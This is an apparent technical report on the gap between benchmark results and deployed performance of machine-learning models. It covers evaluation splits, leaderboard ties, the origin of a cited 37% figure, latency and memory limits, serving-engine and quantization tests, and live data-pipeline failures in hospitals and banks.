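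*Beyond IID* compares three of these models with eight older methods on 142 datasets selected from 1,128. The foundation models did very well on small datasets and were competitive up to about 100,000 training rows. They trailed the older methods on the time-ordered datasets as a group, but 57% of those datasets have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. When the researchers analyzed size and time order together, size made a significant difference and time order did not. Time order could still have an effect too small to detect with 142 datasets.

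The foundation models also did badly on grouped data, where all the rows from one hospital or customer must go in either the training set or the test set. This resembles the situation of a hospital that buys a model trained on other hospitals' data. On two grouped datasets, the ranking of the models after a random split was compared with the ranking after a split that kept the groups together. The agreement was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. About a quarter of the pairs of models changed order in the first dataset and a fifth in the second.

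Several of the researchers develop the foundation models in the comparison, and some work for a company that develops them commercially. Their finding about time order suits their interest in these models, but their findings about large and grouped data go against it, which makes those findings easier to believe.

*TabDivER* (2026) tests foundation models on only six of TabReD's eight datasets, because the other two have more than 500 columns, which the models can't handle. One of the two is the loan data, the closest dataset in TabReD to a bank's problem. The paper also describes a problem that Rubachev and colleagues suspected with retrieval, where the similar past rows that a model looks up may have outdated outcomes.

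*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) provides one piece of evidence that rankings hold fairly well when the data changes. It uses three datasets in which the test cases differ from the training cases in place, income or the mix of outcomes, but not in date. Every foundation model did worse on the unfamiliar cases, by 0.003 to 0.060. But the models that did better on familiar cases also tended to do better on unfamiliar ones, as earlier researchers had found with older methods.

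### Models that tie on the test

Rankings are least useful when the leading models are nearly tied, because models with equal test scores can behave differently in use, a problem D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. TabReD contains signs of this. The 15 runs of each method generally gave more varied scores on later data than on a random test set, most noticeably for house prices, delivery times and discount offers. A leaderboard hides this variation by averaging the runs, but a bank that trains a model once gets a single run. Suppose one method averages an AUC of 0.860 with runs between 0.840 and 0.880, and another averages 0.855 with runs between 0.850 and 0.860. The first ranks higher, but a bank with an unlucky seed would get a worse model than any the second method produces.

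Cai and Ye's two ways of choosing validation data produced almost exactly the same average gain, but they differed in how much they increased the spread between runs, which the averages don't show. Random validation data increased the spread by 154%, while the split that Cai and Ye designed increased it by 17%. For LightGBM, the increases were 616% and 9%.

A developer can reduce the problem by training several models and averaging their outputs, so that their arbitrary differences partly cancel out. This may be one reason ensembles kept their advantage on TabReD. However, running several models for every payment takes more computing.

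Buyers of language models face a similar difficulty, although they are comparing different companies' products rather than repeated runs of one method. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmark results, but on the real tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

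The index had also been a poor guide to performance on real tasks a month earlier. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on real tasks, with 65% each. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was joint first on the index and Fable 5.1 was behind it.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores don't match performance on real work. Benchmark designers often want to measure progress over earlier models rather than compare a model with a person. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model with a particular benchmark in mind. Epoch's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, require a model to find the relevant background and use several tools.

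Epoch's comparison is small, however. The October round had 11 tasks, so scoring zero instead of full marks on one lowers the average by 9 points, and a 17-point gap could come from about two tasks. Epoch is also a single employer with unusual work, so a bank can't use its results to choose a model for reading loan applications. The results do show that two models with the same benchmark score may perform very differently on a particular employer's tasks.

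### Where the 37% figure comes from

An often-repeated figure puts the gap between laboratory and production performance at 37%. It comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), which proposes judging AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps) on cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability (CLEAR). The paper gives the gap as one reason companies need the framework. It attributes the figure to a 2024 paper by "Liu et al." on teams of agents at Amazon Web Services, not to Mehta's own experiments.

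The 37% figure comes from *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), but it has been credited to the wrong people and misinterpreted. Shu and colleagues wrote 90 scenarios, 30 each for travel planning, mortgages and software development. One language model played the user, another simulated the results of the agents' actions and a third judged whether the agents had succeeded. In the software scenarios, a team of agents succeeded 90% of the time and a single agent with all the team's tools succeeded 53% of the time, a difference of 37 percentage points.

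Both numbers come from the same simulation, so the 37-point difference measures the advantage of a team over a single agent, not performance in production. The advantage was smaller in the other two subjects, at 30 points in travel and 10 in mortgages, the only one of the three close to banking.

Mehta's own study can't support the figure either, because it didn't measure how the agents did in actual use. Mehta ran six agents on 300 tasks and asked 15 people who lead AI projects in companies to rate how ready the agents were for use. The CLEAR score had a correlation of 0.83 with these ratings, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The ratings are expert opinions, although Mehta describes the result as predicting "production success".

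In Wild-Time, an earlier benchmark of five datasets that change over time, performance fell by about 20% on average on later data, according to Rubachev and colleagues. This figure is better founded because it comes from an actual comparison of results, but it covers only the effect of time, and Wild-Time did not focus on tabular data.

### What better tests would fix

The benchmark reformers are right that the old tests misled people about which methods to use. Retrieval models led on academic data but fell behind on TabReD, and *Beyond IID* found that a random split distorted the ranking on the two grouped datasets it checked. A time-based test would also give the bank a more realistic score for its acceptance criterion, which may be more useful to it than a corrected ranking.

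But ranking mistakes seem too small to explain most of the disappointments. A lender that chose a retrieval model over XGBoost would have lost about 0.015 of AUC on TabReD's loan data, while the Toronto kidney model lost 0.40 when its images arrived in a different file format. TabReD couldn't have revealed a fault like that because its rows had already been through a company's data pipeline before the researchers used them. Boosted trees were also a strong choice before and after the reforms, so many firms would have picked the same model either way.

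The case for better tests is stronger for language models, since models that tied on Epoch's index differed by 17 points in real work. But Epoch found the difference by having its own staff grade answers to its own tasks. A bank copying the method would have to supply its own tasks and graders, which is closer to what Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to do than to building a better public benchmark.

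## How latency, memory and cost limits change the choice of model

The TabReD ranking does not account for how long a model takes to answer, but a bank has to answer while the customer waits at the checkout. Limits on time, memory and cost rule out some models and change others. Engineers often make a model fit by shortening its input or storing its numbers less precisely. When they do, the bank runs a slightly different model from the one that did well on the benchmark.

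### Why an average latency is not enough

Latency is the time one request takes. Suppose a bank has 100 milliseconds (ms) to score a payment and falls back on its old fraud rules whenever the new model is late. The bank can't work out how often that will happen from an average latency of 40 ms. It can use the p99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish. If the p99 is 90 ms, at most 1% of payments miss the limit. At a million payments a day, a model that is late 5% of the time leaves 40,000 more payments to the old rules than one that is late 1% of the time.

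Percentiles can mislead too. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a system that screens payments for money laundering within 200 ms, gives the example of 99 fast requests and one that takes 900 ms. If the fast ones take 5 ms each, software that interpolates between the two slowest requests reports a p99 of 14 ms, although no request took that long. The system's developers prefer to report the latency of an actual request. But the usual way to do that is to take the 99th-fastest request, which gives a p99 of 5 ms, so the slow request has no effect on the result. A larger sample is a better remedy, since a hundred requests provide little information about the slowest 1%.

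The developers scored 2,000 payments, and the 99th-percentile latency (p99) still varied between 3.6 and 8.0 ms from run to run, depending on what else the machine was doing. They also note that the p99s of the separate stages don't add up to the p99 of the whole, because the slowest data lookup and the slowest calculation rarely occur on the same payment.

### What payment companies chose

According to *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), the payments company Ant International allows 250 ms for a whole fraud decision and 120 ms of that for running the model. Fetching the customer's past transactions takes another 50 to 60 ms. The model is a neural network with 93 million parameters that reads up to 300 past events. On an Nvidia A10 GPU, it takes 47 ms on average, with a p95 of 56 ms and a p99 of 80 ms. Ant's engineers needed quantization and faster code to reach these speeds.

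From June to October 2026, Ant randomly assigned about 28 million payments to this heavier model or one of two older ones. The heavier model stayed within the budget, and its chargebacks (payments reversed after cardholders dispute them) were 37.74% lower by value than with boosted trees that Ant refitted regularly.

The size of the model is unclear, though. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, report the same latencies and trial results for a model that uses about 1.7 billion parameters per request. The smaller network may be a component of the larger one, but the two are very unlikely to have the same latency to the hundredth of a millisecond. Ant's figures are good evidence that a neural network can meet a 120 ms limit, but they don't show how large that network was. Han and colleagues also report that, to meet the limit, Ant works out the connections between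 users in advance and only looks them up when a payment arrives, so the model presumably misses very recent connections.

American Express had a much tighter latency limit of 2 ms. According to NVIDIA, American Express's neural network missed the limit on ordinary processors but met it on GPUs, where it ran 50 times faster. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so it had a reason to publicize this case. American Express uses the network together with its long-standing boosted-tree model. Without GPUs, it would have had to keep using the boosted trees alone or find a smaller network. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020) reports that the fraud-detection company Feedzai mostly used tree-based models in production because they were simpler and generally faster.

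In *TREASURE* (2025), Yeh, Saini and colleagues at Visa capped each card's history at 512 transactions, which limits the computing needed for each payment and covers more than two years for most cardholders. They call the latency feasible for live payments but give no figure, and Visa had not fully deployed the model. *TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, describes a model variant that is more accurate than another and takes about 2.5 times as long, but still meets the company's latency limit.

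In Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer at the online payments company puts the time for a fraud decision at under 100 ms. In 2022 the company replaced a combination of boosted trees and a neural network with a neural network alone, mainly because the trees were slow to retrain. Training time fell by more than 85%, to under two hours, so engineers could try several ideas in a day. Simply deleting the trees would have reduced recall by 1.5%, so the engineers had to redesign the network to avoid the loss.

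These cases suggest that a latency limit of 100 to 250 ms doesn't force a company to use a simple model if it has GPUs and enough engineers. The limit does affect how much history the model reads and how fresh some of its inputs are. The sample is biased, however, because companies rarely publish papers about models that were too slow.

### Batching and memory

Language models take far longer per request than fraud models, and serving them cheaply depends on batching, which means processing several requests together. Suppose a bank's GPU needs 20 ms to process one request and 32 ms to process eight together. It can handle 50 requests a second one at a time, or 250 in batches of eight. But if requests arrive every 5 ms, the first in each batch waits 35 ms for the other seven and then takes 32 ms to process, so its latency is 67 ms instead of 20 ms. The bank still has to batch, because 200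 requests arrive each second and the queue would otherwise keep growing.

Modern serving engines, the programs that run a language model for its users, reduce waiting time by letting new requests join a batch that is already running. Each added request still slows the others a little and takes up memory, which often limits how many requests can run at once.

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the software running the model keeps intermediate results for each earlier token in an attention cache. The GPU's memory has to hold a cache for each request, as well as the model's parameters (weights) and some working space.

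Take Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8.2 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a GPU with 48 GB. Its published configuration has 36 layers, each with 8 heads whose results go into the cache. For each token, every head stores two lists of 128 numbers, called the key and the value. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token takes

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes.

A request with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output therefore needs about 0.3 GB of cache by the time it finishes. The weights take about 8 GB at 8 bits per parameter. If the engine leaves a tenth of the GPU's memory free as working space, about 35 GB remain for the cache, enough for roughly 115 such requests. Doubling the output to 2,048 tokens cuts that to about 77. Storing the weights at 16 bits instead would cut it from 115 to about 88, so a bank that quantizes the weights can serve more customers from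 the same GPU.

### The MasterControl tests

MasterControl sells quality-management software to more than 1,200 companies, many of them in the life sciences. Three of its staff, Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali, described in *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (November 2026) how the company tests serving engines before it uses them. Their tool, Runway, plans the tests and stores the results, and Nvidia's open-source program AIPerf sends the requests and measures the response times.

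One study compared two engines, vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, running Qwen3-8B on a 48 GB GPU at default settings. The tests covered 12 combinations of input and output length at five levels of concurrency (the number of requests handled at once), for 60 matched comparisons.

| Requests at once | Higher throughput | Lower p95 latency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | TensorRT-LLM by 35% | TensorRT-LLM in all 12 combinations |
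| 5 | TensorRT-LLM by 13% | TensorRT-LLM in all 12 |
| 10 | TensorRT-LLM by 10% | TensorRT-LLM in all 12 |
| 50 | vLLM by 3% | TensorRT-LLM in 7 of 12 |
| 100 | vLLM by 19% | vLLM in all 12 |

TensorRT-LLM had the higher throughput with one request at a time, but the other engine overtook it somewhere between 10 and 50 simultaneous requests. A company that tested only with single requests would pick TensorRT-LLM, which would be the slower engine if it had 100 users at once.

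Akre and colleagues suspect that TensorRT-LLM's higher latency comes from a default setting in its scheduler, the part that decides when each request starts. Under this setting, the scheduler starts a request only if it can guarantee cache space for the whole answer, so it may run fewer requests at once. The researchers didn't test this explanation on the 12 combinations. By the arithmetic above, only two of these would run out of cache space at 100 requests, yet vLLM had the lower p95 latency in all 12, so something else probably contributes.

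The setting can matter a great deal, though. In a separate test on a larger GPU, using the company's own prompts for extracting names and other details from text, the team switched TensorRT-LLM to a less cautious policy. In its notes, the team attributed 2.55 times the throughput to this change. With each engine at its best settings and 64 requests at once, vLLM handled 20.9 requests a second, only 8% more than TensorRT-LLM's 19.3.

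The same tests covered speculative decoding, in which a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. It more than doubled the throughput of both engines when they handled one request at a time. With 64 requests at a time, it raised TensorRT-LLM's throughput by 45% but cut vLLM's by 20%. The team set vLLM to draft five tokens, though the model's developers suggest two, and this may have slowed it.

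Akre and colleagues also compared two rented servers with different GPUs, using vLLM and 80 matched cells. One cost $1.861 an hour and the other $3.363, or 1.81 times as much. The more expensive server had 1.82 to 2.13 times the throughput, depending on concurrency, so each request cost 1% to 15% less. The 15% saving came with one request at a time (1.81 / 2.13 = 0.85). These savings depend on keeping the server busy, because a bank pays by the hour whether or not requests arrive. If its traffic fits on the cheaper server, the more expensive one costs 81% more to handle the same requests.

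Runway compares the results with a threshold file, a good example of an acceptance criterion that a computer can check. The published extract sets a critical maximum of 2.5 for the p95 latency of a whole request and a warning maximum of 150 for the median time to the first token. A run that breaks a critical threshold fails, and one that breaks only a warning threshold gets the verdict "partial". The tool stores the file's version number with each result, so the company can show an auditor which thresholds applied when it released a configuration.

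A validator could still find fault with this. The extract gives no units, though it presumably means 2.5 seconds and 150 milliseconds, and a missing measurement produces only a "partial" verdict. Runway reuses stored results without comparing engine settings, so engineers who change the scheduler setting have to give the run a new name, or they would apparently get the old result back. This is a serious gap because one setting can more than double the throughput.

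Akre and colleagues ran each test once, so vLLM's 3% lead at 50 requests may be noise, as may the 1% and 2% cost savings at five and ten requests. The change from a 35% lead for one engine to a 19% lead for the other is less likely to be noise, because it follows a steady trend across five levels of concurrency. The engine and server comparisons used generated text of fixed lengths, and the company had not yet measured the lengths of its real requests. The team tested its own company's tool, which is not public, and did not measure answer quality.

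### Fewer bits and changed answers

Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from the internet company Cloudflare, takes 54 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for a 48 GB GPU, but 29 GB at 8 bits and 17 GB at 4 bits. Engineers usually check a quantized model by comparing its benchmark accuracy with the original's.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that comparing a language model's accuracy before and after quantization misses many changes in its answers. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

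They attribute the near-balance to how sure the models are. Rounding a model's numbers shifts the probability it gives each option slightly, so an answer is most likely to change when the top two options are nearly tied, which is more common among wrong answers. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2, 13% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5% of the right ones. Some of the wrong answers changed to right ones, which roughly made up for the right answers that were lost.

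*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that average accuracy can't guarantee stable answers. Between two versions of a model, let *a* be the share of cases that go from right to wrong and *b* the share that go from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by *b* − *a*, while *a* + *b* of the cases flip. If both versions are right 84% of the time, anywhere from 0 to 32% of cases could flip.

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured how many decisions flip without any quantization. They used the 27-billion-parameter Clef and a 9-billion-parameter version, both of which choose from a fixed list of options, such as 77 kinds of banking query. They changed one thing at a time and counted how many of 2,400 decisions came out differently.

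| Change | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart the same server (engine llama.cpp) | 0 | 0 |
| Restart the same server (engine vLLM) | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Process eight requests together instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Switch engine, still at 16 bits | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Quantize to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Quantize to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Quantizing to 4 bits changed far more decisions than anything else. Quantizing to 8 bits usually changed more than a restart or a new engine did, though not always by a clear margin. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original, but it changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

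*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that judge which of two answers is better. Rounding one of them to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.07 points.

The flips mostly affect questions the original model was unsure about. For the smaller Clef model, 86% to 100% of them, depending on the version, fell on the 16% of questions where the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7. A bank could send those questions to the 16-bit model and let the lower-precision version answer the rest. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that sending 17% to 18% of questions to the 16-bit model brought agreement with it to at least 99.5%. On their own company's data, it took 26% to 30%. The method can't catch every flip. One 4-bit version also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original was at least 90% sure of.

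Quantization can still be a good choice when it causes flips. The 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about as much memory as the 9-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and the better of its 4-bit versions was about 1.45 points more accurate. A bank choosing a model for the first time should probably take the larger one. The choice is different for a bank that has already validated the 16-bit version, because switching would change some decisions that its validator has checked. In the invented fraud model, a payment that scored 0.71 might now score 0.69 and fall below a threshold of 0.7.

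All these tests ran on one type of device with two closely related models. The researchers restarted each version only once or twice, so the restart figures are the least certain in the table.

### Collision avoidance on old aircraft computers

Aircraft computers have stricter memory limits, partly because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds, the time until the two are no longer separated vertically, and the last advice given. From these it looks up a score for each of five pieces of advice: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

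The original table of scores for an aircraft collision avoidance system takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, which still left more than 2 GB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimated that a version under 120 MB would fit on computers that aircraft already carry. They trained neural networks to reproduce the scores using 2.4 MB.

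The best and second-best scores in the table are often close, so a small error can change the advice. With ordinary training, a network gave the same turning advice as the table in only 72% to 74% of cases. When Julian and colleagues penalized errors more heavily if they could change which advice ranked first, agreement rose to between 90% and 94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the neural version did better than the table on most safety and operational measures and slightly worse on one. The researchers think the network smooths out jumps between neighboring table entries.

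The neural networks do not seem to have replaced the ACAS Xu lookup tables. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that a version with 45 small networks would always prevent a collision. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) still calls the tables the certified logic and the networks approximations.

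Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the tables advise no action, but in only 57% to 70% of states where they advise a turn. An average over all states would be high despite the weaker agreement on turns, because most states need no action. The earlier figures of 90% to 94% came from a single network that took all seven inputs, which may explain some of the difference.

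A network that disagrees with the table isn't necessarily less safe. A weak left turn may work as well as a strong one, and the simulations by Julian and colleagues favored the networks. But the certificate covers the table, so a manufacturer that swaps in a network can't rely on the table's evidence where the two differ, and would need new evidence that the network's advice is safe.

Boniol and colleagues propose a compression method that avoids this problem. They turn the table into binary decision diagrams, which merge branches of a decision tree that lead to the same result. The diagrams give the same advice as the table for every state in it, but they store only the best advice and drop the scores. ACAS Xu averages these scores over several possible positions of the other aircraft to allow for sensor error, so the diagrams alone can't do everything the table does.

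### What a change of engine, card or bit width makes void

When a bank changes how it runs a model, its evidence about the training data and the model's design still applies, but its earlier test results are less reliable.

| Change | Speed and cost results | Average accuracy | Individual decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New engine | Void | Probably still good | Void for close cases |
| New graphics card | Void | Needs a check | Void for close cases |
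| Fewer bits | Void, along with the memory figures | Void | Void |

Every row includes the speed and cost results. A new engine or one new setting changed MasterControl's throughput by more than many acceptance criteria would allow, and a new card roughly doubled it. A different number of simultaneous users can have the same effect without any software change.

Switching engines affects average accuracy less than it affects individual decisions. In the tests by Blagojevich and Sunderland, doing so at 16 bits changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02 points, although 0.25% to 0.67% of the 2,400 decisions changed. They tested only one type of device, but they cite another study in which the type and number of GPUs, together with the batch size, changed accuracy by up to 9%.

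The bank should test accuracy again after reducing the number of bits, even if the average is likely to hold, because the loss varies. At 4 bits it ranged from 0.02 to 0.95 points. The bank should run the old and new versions on the same past payments and count the decisions that got worse separately from those that got better. It should also restart the new version several times, repeating the test each time. In the vLLM tests, a restart alone changed up to about a seventh as many decisions as quantizing to 4 bits did, and a single comparison could not separate the two effects.

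## Does the live data pipeline supply what the model was tested on?

A bank can keep the same engine, graphics card and bit width and still get worse results than in testing, because the live model may receive different data. Developers usually train and test on records from a data warehouse, a database of records copied from a company's working systems and tidied for analysis. In live use, the inputs come straight from the working systems. Engineers call a mismatch between the test data and the live data "training–serving skew". The Toronto kidney images were a simple example.

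### One payment, two sets of inputs

Suppose a customer pays €84.50 at an online electronics shop. The table compares the data the invented fraud model might have received at the time with what the bank's data warehouse might hold for that payment six months later.

| Input | In the warehouse | At the moment of payment | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merchant's risk rating | High | Medium | An analyst raised the rating a week later |
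| Amount | 84.50 | 8450 | The payment system counts in cents |
| Type of merchant | 5732 | ELEC | The two systems use different codes |
| Payments on the card in the past hour | 6 | 4 | Two payments had not arrived yet |
| Customer's home country | Spain | Blank | The address check runs overnight |
| Average payment over 30 days | €61 | €47 | One team's code ignores refunds and the other's subtracts them |

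None of these differences would stop the software. It would fill the blank with a default value and return a score as usual, but for a payment a hundred times too large.

The risk rating is leakage if the analyst raised it because of frauds at that shop. An out-of-time test would not reveal this, because the later payments come from the same warehouse. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that recommend products or videos, where a training record can include things the user did after the recommendation.

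Companies with plenty of engineers and no regulator to satisfy have this problem too. According to *USDB* (2026), developers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, often see a recommendation model improve its AUC in offline tests and then do worse with real users, mainly because the record of a user's recent behavior differs between testing and live use. *Memory Layer* (2026) reports a 5% to 12% gap between training error and live error in another recommendation system. The paper attributes the gap to the live model using older inputs from a different source.

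### How much accuracy hospitals lose

A live model can do worse because its data pipeline is different or because the world has changed since the test, and most studies can't tell these apart. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, separated them for a model at the University of Michigan's hospital that predicts which inpatients will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection. On warehouse data from 2019–20, the model had an AUC of 0.778. It then ran silently on live data for 2020–21, covering 26,864 hospital stays, and had an AUC of 0.767. Afterwards, the researchers extracted the same 2020–21 stays from the warehouse and ran the model again. This time its AUC was 0.783. The total loss therefore splits into two parts:

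0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011.

The change of year did not lower the AUC, but the live pipeline lowered it by 0.016. That drop was not statistically significant, since only 188 of the stays involved an infection. The model's calibration also got worse, mainly because of the change of year.

The two pipelines disagreed more than the average suggests. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Differences in past medications hurt the model's performance most. When the researchers replaced the live medication values with the warehouse ones, the AUC for the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787. Medication histories could differ because the warehouse received its data up to a week late, so the team had to fill in the most recent days from another source. The live pipeline also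 failed to run on 10 of 356 days, which probably accounts for most of the largest differences in patients' scores.

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, found bigger losses at Stanford when they silently ran 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test will give an abnormal result. All 12 had a lower AUC on live data than on warehouse data, by 0.01 to 0.08 and about 0.05 on average. The researchers suspect some combination of drift, inputs that were not available in time and imperfect matching of the two data sources. The warehouse data ended in 2021 and the live trial ran in early 2023, so the pipeline may not explain the whole drop.

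Carefully matching live inputs to the original data can sometimes avoid a loss in performance. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) used the same Stanford software for a model that predicts the result of a genetic test for blood cancers. They matched each warehouse input to its live equivalent, and the AUC was 0.77 live against 0.76 on old data, even though a record system update renamed some medications during the trial. But they had planned for only 100 live cases, and the margin of error ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so a loss of 0.05 could easily have gone unnoticed. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* also describes reliable live data transfers, with a modest drop in AUC, for a model that predicts deaths after surgery.

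### The intensive-care bed study

Missing live data can also change which model looks best. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) found this at University College London Hospitals, part of Britain's National Health Service, in *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed*. They wanted to predict how many intensive-care beds the next day's planned operations would need at each of three sites.

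The researchers used 38,656 operations from May 2019 to December 2023, training the models on the oldest 70% and testing them on the newest 15%. One model had 31 inputs that hospitals record routinely, such as the patient's age, the planned length of the operation and laboratory results. The other had 38 inputs, which also included information from the pre-assessment form, where staff record a patient's fitness for surgery, and the bed type selected at booking. Both models estimated each patient's probability of needing intensive care, and the researchers combined these probabilities to forecast how many beds would be needed that day. For example, three patients with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would be expected to need 1.5 beds between them.

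The hospital's existing system counts the patients for whom staff have requested an intensive-care bed. If nobody has recorded a patient's destination, the system treats the patient as going to an ordinary ward.

From April 26 to May 17, 2024, the models ran silently on live records of 710 operations, and 81 of the patients went to intensive care. The table gives the results for predictions made one day before surgery, with old data first and live data second. The bed error is the root mean square error, roughly how many beds the daily forecast was off by, with large misses counting more.

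| Measure | 31-input model | 38-input model | Booking system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.91, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.88 | Not applicable |
| Precision | 77%, 74% | 80%, 65% | 86%, 60% |
| Sensitivity | 55%, 39% | 61%, 46% | 80%, 61% |
| Bed error, site A | 1.10, 1.28 | 0.98, 1.37 | 0.96, 1.64 |
| Bed error, site B | 1.01, 1.46 | 1.01, 1.62 | 0.92, 0.97 |
| Bed error, site C | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.69, 0.96 | 0.39, 1.16 |

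On old data, the 38-input model forecast beds at least as well as the smaller model at every site, and the booking system beat both. On live data, the smaller model beat the larger one everywhere and beat the booking system at sites A and C, which handle 72% of the operations. Hunter and colleagues estimate that the smaller model makes about one fewer wrong prediction every three days than the booking system at these two sites. A simple formula based on the day of the week and the number of operations was out by more than 4.5 beds.

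The pre-assessment and booking fields were 85% to 95% complete in the old records but 45% to 55% in the live ones. Staff had evidently filled in many of them later, and the extract did not show this. Laboratory results and operation details were 90% to 95% complete in both. Anyone relying on the old data would have kept the booking system or, if they wanted a model, chosen the wrong one.

The evidence that data completeness fell sharply is much stronger than the evidence that the models' ranking changed. The live trial lasted only three weeks, and the researchers could not calculate margins of error for the bed forecasts. The two models had the same live AUC, and the larger one still identified more of the patients who went to intensive care. Hunter and colleagues also suggest that the smaller model did better partly because simple models often cope better with new data, but their results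 can't separate this effect from that of the missing fields.

### Connecting a model to a hospital, a bank and a drug plant

Hospitals exchange records through a standard called FHIR and images through one called DICOM. In the Stanford system, when a doctor clicks on a test order, the record system sends the patient's identifier to the model's server. The server fetches the patient's data through FHIR and other interfaces, converts them to the form the model was trained on, runs the model and can send the result back to the doctor's screen. These standards specify how systems exchange data, but someone still has to match each model input to the hospital's data.

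Medical images need their own data setup. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes five NHS hospitals that tried to install software for finding spinal fractures in CT scans. Each needed an on-site server, a rule for forwarding the right scans from the image archive, and an encrypted connection to the supplier's cloud service. Four hospitals analyzed their first patient's scan 7 to 13 months after data-protection approval, and the fifth withdrew. External IT suppliers, a shortage of hospital IT staff and gaps in local skills all caused delays.

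A larger NHS program to install chest-imaging AI in 66 trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals, had similar trouble. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first trusts were supposed to start in December 2023, but only 24 were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. Contracts caused some of the delay. Staff who chose the products also complained that suppliers' plans for connecting them did not reflect the local IT systems.

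A bank's core banking system holds the official record of accounts and payments. Other systems often receive copies in batch files at set times, and a mistake in those files can keep payments from reaching a model at all. Metro Bank in Britain had this problem from June 2016 in its system for detecting money laundering, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined the bank £16.7 million.

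When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record carried the next day's date. The program that built the batch file looked for the previous day's date, so it left the record out. The monitoring system therefore had no record of the account and rejected every payment on it until the account record was updated. The error affected about 166,000 accounts and left 46.5 million transactions worth £31.5 billion unmonitored before the bank fixed it in July 2019. The FCA does not describe the system as machine learning, but a model in its place would have missed the same payments, and measuring its accuracy on the payments it did receive could not have revealed them.

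In 2022, software at Equifax, a US credit bureau, calculated some credit score inputs wrongly even though the underlying records had arrived. According to the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), a code change made some inputs use a fixed date instead of the current one. Over about three weeks, more than 600,000 people received credit scores at least 10 points too low, although nobody had changed the scoring formulas.

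In a drug plant, the physical equipment is part of the data pipeline. A model that inspects glass vials for particles might be trained on pictures from a laboratory bench. Pictures from the production line may look different because a new lamp is brighter, a cleaner has nudged the camera, or a different supplier's glass reflects light differently. The line's controller also has to trigger the camera at the right moment and match each result to the right vial. At 600 vials a minute, one passes every tenth of a second, so if a rejection were applied one vial late, the line would remove a good vial and let the bad one through. The plant could check the whole system by running vials with known defects through the line at the start of each shift.

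### What engineers add

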